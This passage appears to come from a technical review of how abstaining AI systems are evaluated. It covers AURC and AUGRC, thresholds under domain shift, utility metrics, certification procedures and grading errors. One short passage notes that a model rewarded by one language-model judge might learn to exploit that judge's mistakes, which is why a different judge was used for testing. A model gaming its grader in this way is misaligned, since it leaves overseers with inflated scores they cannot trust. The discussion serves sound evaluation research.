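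For tied answers, the paper averages the score over every possible order. If the top three answers of the ten-answer list had the same confidence, AUGRC would be 0.140, with individual orders giving values from 0.130 to 0.150. AURC would range from 0.222 to 0.372 across the same orders, so AUGRC is much less sensitive to ties near the top.

### The dispute over confident errors

Traub and colleagues argue that ordinary risk suits a single threshold but not an average over many thresholds. Ordinary risk is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the system shows it, so it leaves out the questions on which the system abstains.

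AURC can consequently favour a system with lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. Traub and colleagues give an example with 20 predictions, and ten are enough to construct another:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Base accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.165 |
| Risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
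| Risk at 60% coverage | 17% | 50% |

X's most confident answer is wrong, and this one error contributes 0.293 of its AURC of 0.303. AUGRC gives the better value to X.

A defender of AURC could reply that Y is the better system at low coverage, because someone who sees only the three most confident answers gets one wrong answer from X and none from Y. That user doesn't care about the questions on which the system abstained, so dividing the errors by the total number of questions would understate the error rate among the answers they see.

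At any single coverage, ordinary and generalised risk rank two systems the same way, because generalised risk is ordinary risk multiplied by the coverage, which is the same for both systems. AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they weight the error rates at different coverages. AURC weights them equally, while AUGRC weights each in proportion to its coverage, so the error rate at 80% coverage counts eight times as much as the error rate at 10%. An error rate of 10% means 80 wrong answers per 1,000 questions at 80% coverage, but 10 at 10% coverage. AUGRC suits an operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers, while AURC suits one who cares about the reliability of each answer shown and might choose a very low coverage.

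Most of the disagreement disappears if the operator knows the likely range of coverage. Galil and colleagues suggest averaging risk over only the required coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC. By either measure, Y is better between 10% and 30% coverage, and X is better from 50% upwards.

The strongest practical objection to AURC's weighting is that a prediction counted as a confident error may be correct. Traub and colleagues examined the images behind the few confident errors that reversed the comparison in their CIFAR-10 example, and found that they were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label. A few bad labels could therefore decide which method has the better AURC.

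NAURC makes this problem worse for very accurate models, because the gap between the random and best possible values is small. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and ranks its answers perfectly, except that one of its ten wrong answers has the highest confidence. Its AUROC is 0.90, but its NAURC is about 0.75, as if the ranking were not much better than random. If that answer was marked wrong by mistake, correcting the mark would reduce NAURC to zero. For a model with 60% accuracy, the same misplaced error would raise NAURC by only about 0.02.

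Weighting confident answers heavily may still be useful in training. In their work on reweighted losses, Zhou and colleagues compare AURC's weighting with that of inverse focal loss, which emphasises examples the model is already confident about. But a weighting that helps a model learn is not necessarily the best one for comparing finished systems.

### How often the choice changes the winner

Traub and colleagues used an existing benchmark of image classifiers to test how much the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, which included house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They averaged the ranks over 500 resamples of each test set so that a few unusual images would not determine the result. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

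The ranks they report for the original test sets, without resampling, differ less between the two metrics. The top three are the same under both on iWildCam, CAMELYON-17 and CIFAR-100.

Some of the changes in ranking also come from tuning. For the main comparison, Traub and colleagues used each metric to select training settings as well as to rank the results. On the BREEDS dataset, one score ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC. With the same settings for both metrics, it ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC, and the top three contained the same scores. The weighting of errors can also change the ranking by itself. On CIFAR-10, the confidence score learned by DeepGamblers, a training method with a built-in option to abstain, moved from eighth under AURC to third under AUGRC even with identical settings.

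### Comparing methods and comparing systems

When several confidence scores are compared on the same answers and test set, AURC, E-AURC and NAURC always rank them in the same order, because the best possible and random values are the same for every score. AUROC and AUGRC also always agree with each other, because accuracy is fixed in the AUGRC formula. The choice between the two groups depends only on how much weight confident errors should have. Within each group, NAURC or AUROC is easier to read because its values for random and perfect rankings are known in advance.

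*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on selective prediction for rare diseases, makes this point about AUGRC. It compares two confidence scores derived from the same predictor's output and confirms the formula on its own results to within 0.00001. Because AUGRC could not independently check AUROC, the paper reports AUROC with the result at a chosen threshold. These can disagree. In one comparison, one score did better on the measure over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although neither difference was conclusive.

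Comparing whole systems requires a metric that still reflects accuracy. The altered ten-answer list from the discussion of AUROC, in which the right answer at rank 8 becomes wrong, illustrates the danger of removing it:

| Metric | Original list | Altered list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 60% | 50% | worse |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.256 | worse |
| AUGRC | 0.130 | 0.155 | worse |
| E-AURC | 0.109 | 0.078 | better |
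| NAURC | 0.38 | 0.24 | better |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.88 | better |

The altered system is no better at any threshold, but E-AURC and NAURC improve just as AUROC does.

Traub and colleagues argue for a joint measure partly because many methods change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Examples include training a model to abstain and, in the 2020 experiment, adding known-domain data to the answering model. AUGRC suits such comparisons if the operator wants to limit errors across all questions, and AURC remains reasonable if low coverage is a realistic choice. If the operator has a fixed target accuracy or coverage, coverage at that accuracy or risk at that coverage is a more direct measure than AUGRC or AURC.

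Some papers have used AUGRC since 2024, but it hasn't replaced AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both. Its system passes uncertain images to a radiologist, so generalised risk is the share of all images that the system keeps and misclassifies. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary of performance. Abdaljalil and colleagues use uncorrected AURC for six language models of differing accuracy.

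## Fixing the threshold before the domain changes

When researchers report coverage at a target accuracy, they usually choose the threshold using the graded test answers. Whitehead and colleagues do this so that a badly chosen threshold doesn't distort their comparison of confidence scores. But the operator of a deployed system has no graded answers from a new domain, and has to choose a threshold on familiar questions and keep it. The accuracy of the answers users see can then fall far below the target.

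### The odds rule

Under fixed score distributions, a threshold accepts the same share T of the right answers and the same share F of the wrong ones in the old domain and the new one. Over all answers, the odds of being right (right answers divided by wrong ones) are a/(1 − a). Among the answers shown, they are

aT / ((1 − a)F) = a/(1 − a) × T/F.

T/F is the same in both domains, so the odds of being correct change by the same factor for the shown answers as for all answers.

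Suppose a threshold gives 90% accuracy on the shown answers when base accuracy is 80%. The odds that an answer is correct are then 9 among the shown answers and 4 overall. If base accuracy falls to 40%, the overall odds fall to 2/3, a sixth of their earlier value. The odds among the shown answers therefore fall from 9 to 1.5, which is an accuracy of 60%.

| Accuracy of shown answers at 80% base accuracy | At 60% base accuracy | At 40% base accuracy | At 20% base accuracy |
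|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 95% | 88% | 76% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The result is the same for every confidence score that meets the assumption, however well it ranks answers. Methods A and B, the invented pair whose ROC curves cross, differ only in coverage. With thresholds set for 90% accuracy at a base accuracy of 80%, A answers 37% of questions and B answers 75%. At a base accuracy of 40%, the same thresholds lead A to answer 28% and B 56%, and each is right on 60% of the questions it answers. An operator could lower B's threshold to bring its coverage back to 75% without grading any answers, but its accuracy would then fall to 49%.

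The drop in coverage gives the operator some information about the new domain. Since coverage is aT + (1 − a)F, an operator who knows T and F from the first domain can solve for the new base accuracy:

a = (coverage − F) / (T − F).

For method B, T is 0.844 and F is 0.375, so a coverage of 56% implies a base accuracy of about 40%. The operator could then raise the threshold to suit the harder domain without grading any answers. This works only if the score distributions stay fixed.

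### How well the rule fits real scores

We can check the rule against the 2020 experiment by Kamath and colleagues, who report accuracy separately for SQuAD and the new domain at a shared threshold. The predictions below come from applying the rule to each of the five new domains and averaging the results. They are approximate because the published accuracies are averages over test sets with different thresholds.

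| Overall target and method | Accuracy on SQuAD | Predicted accuracy in the new domain | Actual accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, MaxProb | 92.45% | 63% | 58.00% |
| 80%, calibrator | 89.09% | 54% | 59.55% |
| 90%, MaxProb | 97.42% | 83% | 71.20% |
| 90%, calibrator | 94.35% | 70% | 72.30% |

MaxProb does worse than the rule predicts, especially at the stricter threshold, so too many wrong answers in the new domain must have high confidence. The calibrator does slightly better than predicted. It gives lower scores to unfamiliar questions, which makes the same threshold stricter in the new domain.

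This reaction to the domain helps users but makes coverage unreliable for estimating base accuracy. At the 80% target, MaxProb's coverage falls from about 59% on SQuAD to 37% in the new domain, which implies a base accuracy of roughly 31%, while the true average is 39%. The calibrator's coverage falls from 76% to 36%, and the formula gives a negative base accuracy.

The ranking can also get worse. When Terven and colleagues moved their Qwen3-14B system from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, the AUROC of its P(True) filter fell from 0.779 to 0.648 and that of the trained selector fell from 0.852 to 0.787. At the 0.65 threshold, the odds that a shown answer was right fell by a factor of 5.8 for the filter and 4.4 for the selector. The rule predicts the same factor for both, but the difference could be due to chance, because the filter showed only 106 answers on NQ-Open and the selector about 73 per training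 run.

### Effective reliability and utility

Some metrics score a system's decisions at a single threshold, which can be chosen before the test. Whitehead and colleagues proposed one such metric, effective reliability, which is the average score per question. A right answer scores one point, a partly right answer earns partial credit, a completely wrong answer loses c points, and an abstention scores zero. The researchers report results for c = 1, 10 and 100, each time choosing the threshold that maximises effective reliability on validation data.

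A system that abstains exactly when its answer is wrong has an effective reliability equal to its base accuracy, which is the highest possible score. A system that never answers scores zero, and one that makes too many mistakes scores below zero. The metric also applies to systems that cannot abstain.

The utility that Terven and colleagues use gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, where τ is the required confidence. Averaged over all questions, it is

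utility = coverage × (selective accuracy − τ).

If every answer is either right or wrong, the two metrics differ only in scale. Effective reliability with penalty c equals (1 + c) times the utility with τ = c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a τ of 50%, a penalty of 10 to 90.9%, and a penalty of 100 to 99.0%. A τ of 65% corresponds to a penalty of about 1.9.

The best threshold depends heavily on the penalty, as the ten-answer list shows:

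| Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Effective reliability, penalty 1 | Effective reliability, penalty 10 | Utility, τ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Top 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.11 |
| Top 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.08 |
| All 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | −3.4 | −0.05 |

With τ = 0.65, the best choice is to show six answers. If base accuracy fell to 30% and the operator kept the score threshold for that choice, selective accuracy would be 59% and utility would be −0.026, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Showing only answers that score above the second-highest score from before the shift would still give a utility of 0.035.

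An answer that is right with probability p has an expected utility of p − τ, so the system should show it only when p is greater than τ. Without graded answers from the domain, the operator has to treat the score as a probability, and a miscalibrated score then leads to bad decisions even if it ranks the answers well. The results of Terven and colleagues, averaged over τ values of 0.65 and 0.85, show how much this matters:

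| Confidence score | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: utility | NQ-Open: AUROC | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncalibrated | 0.779 | 71.0% | −0.075 | 0.648 | 50.7% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated on TriviaQA | 0.779 | 20.2% | 0.024 | 0.648 | 10.7% | −0.031 |
| Selector, calibrated on TriviaQA | 0.852 | 30.9% | 0.042 | 0.787 | 9.5% | −0.012 |

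Calibration doesn't change the ranking of P(True), so AUROC is the same in the first two rows. But on TriviaQA, calibration takes P(True) from worse than never answering to slightly better. On NQ-Open, all three scores do worse than never answering, even though the selector's AUROC there is a little higher than that of P(True) on TriviaQA. This shows that good ranking can't make up for a threshold that no longer suits the domain.

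A utility close to zero may only mean that the system rarely answers. With τ at 0.85, the calibrated P(True) filter showed only one of the 500 NQ-Open answers, which was wrong, and had a utility of −0.002. The selector answered 4.3% of the questions with 66% accuracy and had a utility of −0.008. The filter had the better utility even though it showed no correct answers, so utility should be reported with coverage.

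### Possible and realised performance

Dancette and colleagues report coverage at a fixed risk, for which they choose the threshold using the test answers, and effective reliability, for which they choose it using familiar data. When they used MaxProb on a 90/10 mixture of 50,000 ordinary and adversarial questions, every model they tried answered fewer than 5% of the questions at 1% risk.

Dancette and colleagues improved on this with a selector trained by a method called Learning from Your Peers. A model may have memorised the answers to its training questions, so its answers to them are a poor guide to its later mistakes. They therefore split the training data into ten parts, trained a model on nine, graded its answers on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They then trained the selector on these grades. With OFA-Large, the most accurate answering model they tested, the selector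 reached 25.38% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 1.30% for MaxProb.

The table gives effective reliability per 100 questions with a penalty of 100.

| Answering model | Confidence score | Coverage at 1% risk | AURC | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA-Large | MaxProb | 1.30% | 8.26 | −2.46 |
| OFA-Large | Selector, peer method | 25.38% | 7.17 | 10.34 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, separate training data | 18.32% | 9.19 | 9.09 |
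| OFA-Base | Selector, same training data as the model | 19.72% | 8.90 | 2.88 |
| OFA-Base | Selector, peer method | 21.58% | 8.74 | 10.88 |

The OFA-Base selector trained on the same data as its answering model has better coverage and AURC than the one trained on separate data, but less than a third of the effective reliability. With its ranking, the model could answer more questions at 1% risk, but the threshold chosen in advance accepted too many wrong answers. At a penalty of 1 or 10, it does slightly better than the selector trained on separate data, so it falls behind only when the penalty for wrong answers is very high.

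A penalty of 100 also makes the score depend on very few answers. About 31 extra mistakes among the 50,000 questions would explain the difference between 9.09 and 2.88. The OFA-Base results also come from single training runs. The much larger difference in coverage between MaxProb and the peer-trained selector is firmer evidence, since the OFA-Large results are averages over five runs.

A larger share of unfamiliar questions made the problem worse. When two-thirds of the questions were adversarial, the peer-trained selectors could still answer around 10% of questions at 5% risk if the threshold was chosen using the test answers. But with thresholds chosen in advance and a penalty of 100, most systems scored below zero.

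### Models trained to abstain

AURC and coverage at a target accuracy don't apply to a model trained to abstain on its own, because it has no adjustable threshold. Effective reliability does apply, but which model scores higher can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. In the earlier example, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second scores higher if the penalty is below about 8.4, and the first scores higher above that.

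Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model's risk with that of a confidence filter at the same coverage, so they don't have to choose a penalty. Measuring the two risks requires graded answers, but matching coverage does not.

Besides TruthRL, they tested two other training methods this way, and both had a higher average risk than the original model with a filter based on agreement among sampled answers. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say it doesn't know the answers to questions it previously got wrong, had an average risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the filtered original model. UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, had an average risk of 32.0%, compared with 24.6% for the filtered original model.

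Changing the reward gives developers little control over coverage. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The three rewards should therefore produce very different behaviour:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Coverage, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions | Coverage, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA |
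|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% | 76.7% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.1% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 79.1% | 51.7% | 38.2% |

In the first two cases, coverage hardly changes. With Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, it changes in the wrong direction. Stating the required confidence in the prompt has a similarly weak effect. Terven and colleagues trained models under several values of τ, but raising the stated value from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only about two percentage points.

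If such a model makes too many mistakes in a new domain, the operator has few options. They can add a confidence filter to withhold more answers, but this won't recover answers the model has already declined to give.

### One threshold for several benchmarks

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on benchmarks covering several kinds of question about images. For each model and confidence score, they chose a single threshold on a pooled sample of up to 60 questions per benchmark and applied it unchanged to every benchmark.

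They score the result by the share of correct decisions, counting both showing a right answer and withholding a wrong one as correct. This share equals effective reliability with a penalty of 1, plus the model's error rate. With a threshold of 0.80 on the ten-answer list, the system shows four right answers and withholds three wrong ones, so 70% of its decisions are correct. Its effective reliability is 0.3 and the model's error rate is 0.4, which add up to 0.7. If a system shows every answer, its share of correct decisions equals its base accuracy.

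The table gives averages over the 12 models on the one benchmark that requires full-sentence answers.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every answer shown | – | – | 68.7% |
| Model may answer "UNKNOWN" | 0.67 | 34% | 76.0% |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 65% | 71.0% |
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.68 | 56% | 63.7% |
| Highest token entropy | 0.64 | 47% | 62.3% |

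Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Token entropy and sample agreement both rank sentence-length answers better than chance, but with the shared threshold, both led to worse decisions than showing every answer. On short answers, sample agreement had the highest share of correct decisions, at 73.4%, compared with 62.0% for showing every answer. Sentences can vary more than single words or multiple-choice letters, so a threshold that suits short answers probably withholds too many good sentences.

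The option to answer "UNKNOWN" gave the best decisions despite its low coverage at 80% accuracy. One likely reason is that "UNKNOWN" means the same thing whatever the length of the answer. Another is that, with a penalty of 1, an answer only has to be more likely right than wrong, whereas the coverage column requires 80% accuracy. The benchmark has only 200 questions, so small differences between the scores mean little.

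Seifi and colleagues got better results by choosing the confidence score according to answer length. They converted token entropy and P(True) to error probabilities on the pooled sample, then used token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones. Over all the benchmarks, 72.1% of decisions were correct, compared with 70.2% for the best single score. But the pooled sample contained questions from every benchmark, so this experiment tests one threshold on several known domains and doesn't show how that threshold would perform on an unforeseen domain.

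### Guarantees for an unchanged domain

A threshold that met the target on a sample of graded answers may have done so by luck. To limit this risk, Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a procedure for deep image classifiers in 2017 that guarantees, with a stated probability, that the true error rate among shown answers is no higher than a chosen limit. Later procedures give the same kind of guarantee. These guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same distribution as the graded sample.

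The procedure in *SHIFT-JEV*, for language models that choose between fixed options, uses one half of a graded sample to propose thresholds and the other half to test them, starting with the strictest. A threshold passes if an upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system abstains on every question.

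With a risk limit of 10% and 90% confidence, a threshold that accepts 100 graded answers passes if at most five are wrong. If none is wrong, 22 answers are enough. A 5% limit requires at least 45 answers, even if none is wrong. In the experiments, certifying a 5% limit on familiar data alone usually failed. The system then answered nothing, so it met the limit only trivially.

The next table gives results for two confidence scores whose thresholds passed this test for a 10% limit. The graded sample included familiar data and two shifted datasets. The 27 tests cover nine other shifted test sets, with three training runs for each.

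| Model and confidence score | AURC | Coverage | Risk | Tests above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MaxProb | 0.229 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned score | 0.228 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxProb | 0.090 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned score | 0.096 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

If the guarantee still applied, we would expect badly chosen thresholds to cause fewer than three failures in 27, not counting failures due to chance variation in the test sets. MaxProb with the smaller model failed 15 times. The learned score did much better, although its AURC was almost the same. With the larger model, the learned score had lower risk at the same coverage despite a slightly worse AURC.

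These AURCs are computed separately for each test set and then averaged, so they don't show how a shared threshold divides the answers between easy and hard sets. *SHIFT-JEV* suggests that the learned score has an advantage because it takes the number of options into account. A probability of 0.6 likely means something different with two options than with 77. Some of the smaller model's improvement also comes from answering fewer questions.

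Failures fell further when the researchers certified one threshold on familiar data and another on the two shifted datasets, then used the stricter one. With a score that also reflected whether the model's output had the expected format, the limit was exceeded in three tests with the smaller model and two with the larger, whose coverage was 52.7%. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on other data.

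### Guarantees under shift

A guarantee for a new domain requires an assumption about how that domain differs from the old one. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of questions changes but the chance of a wrong answer to any particular question does not. They also assume a limit on how much more common any kind of question can become. A score that gives the exact chance of being right for each question stays accurate under covariate shift, but if the score distributions are fixed instead, it becomes overconfident as base accuracy falls.

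Their procedure certifies a threshold only if it can establish both that risk is at most α and that coverage is at least a required minimum β. Without the coverage condition, a system could satisfy the guarantee by answering almost nothing.

The procedure needs graded answers from the old domain and ungraded questions from the new one. It uses the ungraded questions to measure coverage at each threshold directly. It also uses them to see how the mix of questions has changed, so that it can give more weight to answers to old questions that resemble the new ones. It then computes a weighted total, adding 1 − α for each wrong answer shown and subtracting α for each right one. A negative total means that risk is below α. This total is the utility from earlier with τ = 1 − α and the sign reversed, so certifying a 10% risk limit means showing that the utility at τ = 0.9 is not negative.

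The amount of data needed depends on how close β is to the highest coverage that any threshold can achieve within the risk limit. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the required number of both graded answers and ungraded questions. Liu and colleagues also prove that if only a limit on the change in the question mix is known, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify a threshold whenever one exists, however much data it has. They therefore divide the questions into groups in advance and assume that every question within a group becomes more or less common by the same factor.

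Having to estimate those factors makes a threshold much harder to certify. In simulations with 1,024 combinations of settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 when it was given the factors and in only eight when it had to estimate them. It never certified a threshold that broke either condition. In one setting, it needed about a million samples to certify reliably, compared with 16,384 for a version that was given the factors. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact reported success in all 1,024 combinations and clearly exceeded its allowed failure rate in 662.

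Liu and colleagues then used SQuAD as the old domain and NewsQA as the new one, and required at most 10% risk and at least 60% coverage. The procedure refused in all 1,000 trials with Llama-3-8B and all 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Grading the NewsQA answers afterwards showed the refusals were justified, since the highest coverage at 10% risk was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. The simpler method reported success with Llama in 99.9% of trials, but the actual risk was 27.8%.

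These trials show that the procedure can avoid certifying a threshold that exceeds the risk limit on real questions, but a procedure that never certified any threshold would have done equally well. The procedure's assumptions also require answers in the same group to have the same error rate in both domains. Groups based on MaxProb would have violated this requirement in the 2020 experiment, where answers with the same score had a much higher error rate in a new domain than on SQuAD. When Liu and colleagues deliberately violated it in a simulation, the procedure certified thresholds that exceeded the risk limit. The ungraded questions could not have revealed the problem.

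## Grading errors, sample size and repeated trials

The calculations so far assume that every grade is correct and that the test questions are typical of what users ask. In practice, graders make mistakes and test sets are finite. AURC and coverage at a strict target accuracy depend heavily on the most confident answers, so a few wrong grades or unrepresentative questions can change which abstention method scores better.

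### Right answers marked wrong

Kamath and colleagues took the 1,000 answers in which the calibrator had the most confidence among those that exact match marked wrong, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. With TriviaQA as the new domain, a person would accept 62% of the sampled answers, because they were valid alternatives to the reference answer or had only slightly different boundaries. With HotpotQA, the figure was 34%.

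If the TriviaQA sample is representative, about 620 of the 1,000 answers were not real errors. If they all came from the 8,000 mixed test questions, regrading them would raise base accuracy from 64.7% to 72.4% and the maximum possible coverage at 80% accuracy from 80.9% to 90.6%.

Some grades were arguably too generous. Kamath and colleagues also sampled 100 right answers on which the calibrator had abstained. For 25% of those from TriviaQA, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer. For 65% of those from HotpotQA, the right answer was the only span in the passage that could plausibly fit, so the model may have guessed it. Low confidence is reasonable in such cases, but it still worsens the measured ranking because the answers are graded as correct.

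### What one changed grade does

Suppose a person checks the answer at rank 3 of the ten-answer list, which was graded wrong, and finds that it is right. The table shows the effect of correcting this grade and the effect of correcting the grade at rank 9 instead. ECE uses the same two bins as before.

| Metric | Original grades | Rank 3 regraded as right | Rank 9 regraded as right |
|---|---|---|---|
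| Base accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.079 | 0.201 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| ECE | 0.152 | 0.218 | 0.052 |

Correcting the grade at rank 3 removes the error that accounted for most of the AURC and triples coverage at 90% accuracy. ECE gets worse because the top six answers are now all correct, but their mean confidence is only 86%.

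Correcting the grade at rank 9 barely changes AURC but lowers AUROC, because a right answer now ranks below two wrong ones. The mistaken grade had made the ranking look better than it was. When exact match marks a right answer wrong, the error therefore favours whichever confidence score ranked that answer lower.

Doubtful grades affected a real comparison on CIFAR-10, where ambiguous and mislabelled images caused the AURC reversal. Traub and colleagues found the same kind of images among the competing method's most confident errors.

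Grading errors become a bigger problem as models improve. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score about 98%, and all of its apparent errors will be grading errors. Its AURC will depend on how confident it was on the questions with wrong reference answers.

### A new domain with worse grading

A model trained on SQuAD learns its conventions, such as how much of a name or date to include in an answer. Reference answers in another dataset may be longer or shorter. If exact match rejects a share m of the correct answers in the new domain, regardless of their confidence, measured selective accuracy at every threshold is about (1 − m) times its true value.

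If the grader marks 20% of correct answers as wrong (m = 20%), a true base accuracy of 60% is measured as 48%. Measured selective accuracy cannot exceed about 80%, except by chance among the first few answers, so even a perfect ranking has almost no coverage at a target accuracy of 90%.

AUROC falls as well. Among the answers that exact match rejects, 77% are wrong and 23% are right. If the true AUROC is 0.90, an accepted answer ranks above a truly wrong one 90% of the time, but above a rejected right one only half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.81. A researcher who saw accuracy, coverage and AUROC all fall might conclude that the model's answers and confidence had become worse, even though only the grading had become less accurate.

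Regrading a sample of confident errors from each domain would reveal this. The sample should include errors from every method in the comparison. Regrading only the calibrator's confident answers would favour it over MaxProb, because grading mistakes among MaxProb's confident answers would remain.

### Automatic graders and answer length

Exact match is even less suitable for language models, which often answer in sentences. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares it with human grades on open-ended questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it would put accuracy at 48% instead of 82%. These one-sided errors reversed the result of a comparison between two confidence rules. Accepting any answer that contains the reference reduced the rejections of correct answers to 19, but also accepted two wrong answers.

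Many researchers instead grade by word overlap. ROUGE-L F1, a common measure, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is the single word "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", those shares are 1 and 1/6, and the score is 0.29. The usual cut-off is 0.5, so this correct answer is graded as wrong, while "Canberra" alone would score 1.

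A long correct answer may be marked wrong, and it may also get a low confidence score because long answers tend to have a low whole-answer probability. Confidence then appears to predict an error, although the answer's length caused both the low score and the wrong grade.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight confidence methods on four datasets, using four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in one brief sentence. When they changed only the grader, the ranking of the confidence methods changed. Answer length, used as a confidence score, was competitive when the grader measured word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers.

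They also had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language model judges agreed with the human grades better than the other automatic graders did. The results of many of these other graders also depended on the cut-off between right and wrong, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

Grading errors do less harm if they are unrelated to confidence, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers marked right that are truly right, and q the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

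measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1).

If grading errors are unrelated to confidence, they move every confidence score's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the scores keep their order as long as p + q is greater than 1. When errors are related to confidence, as they are through answer length, they distort each score's AUROC differently and can change the order.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a grader that reverses each grade with a fixed probability. With a 10% chance of reversal, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82. This formula agrees with the one from Santilli and colleagues when right and wrong answers are equally common. But if 90% of the answers are right, half of those marked wrong are actually right, and the Santilli formula gives a measured AUROC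 of only 0.70. Random grading errors can therefore make a good ranking look much worse when the model is very accurate.

### Choosing and checking a judge

The choice of grader also gives researchers a way to make their own method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each confidence score ranked in the top three on question answering tests. They first averaged results over several language model judges, then chose the most favourable grader for each score:

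| Confidence score | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Whole-answer probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Answer length ranked in the top three in nearly a third of cases even with the averaged judges, which conflicts with the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where it ranked last. Longer answers may really be wrong more often on some datasets, so a good result for length does not prove that the grader is biased.

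Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that an AUC measured with a single judge has a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. However, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that repeated runs of a judge reduce random variation but not the judge's systematic errors.

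A judge's errors can also be related to the system under test. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as judge and as a source of confidence could inflate measured performance. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models during training with one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and tested them with another, gpt-oss-20b. A model that learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes would be less likely to benefit in the test.

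Zhang and colleagues also excluded invalid outputs, for which confidence is undefined, and compared every method on the same remaining questions. This isolates the quality of abstention, but an operator would still have to handle the invalid outputs.

Researchers can check an automatic grader by grading a sample of replies themselves. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports such a check on 300 replies, which the researchers labelled without knowing which model had written them or how the automatic graders had scored them. For each main version of a model, the sample included 20 random replies and five on which the primary grader and a fixed rule disagreed. The random replies show how often the grader is wrong in ordinary use, and the disagreements add more difficult cases. Because those disagreements make up a fifth of the sample, the primary grader's overall agreement with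 the researchers' labels probably understates its agreement in ordinary use.

### How few answers decide coverage at 90% accuracy

Even if every answer were graded correctly, another sample of questions would give different results. In the 2020 experiment, MaxProb's coverage at 90% accuracy was 21.07%. That is about 1,690 answers to 8,000 questions, and about 169 of those answers were wrong. With that many answers, the standard error of selective accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points.

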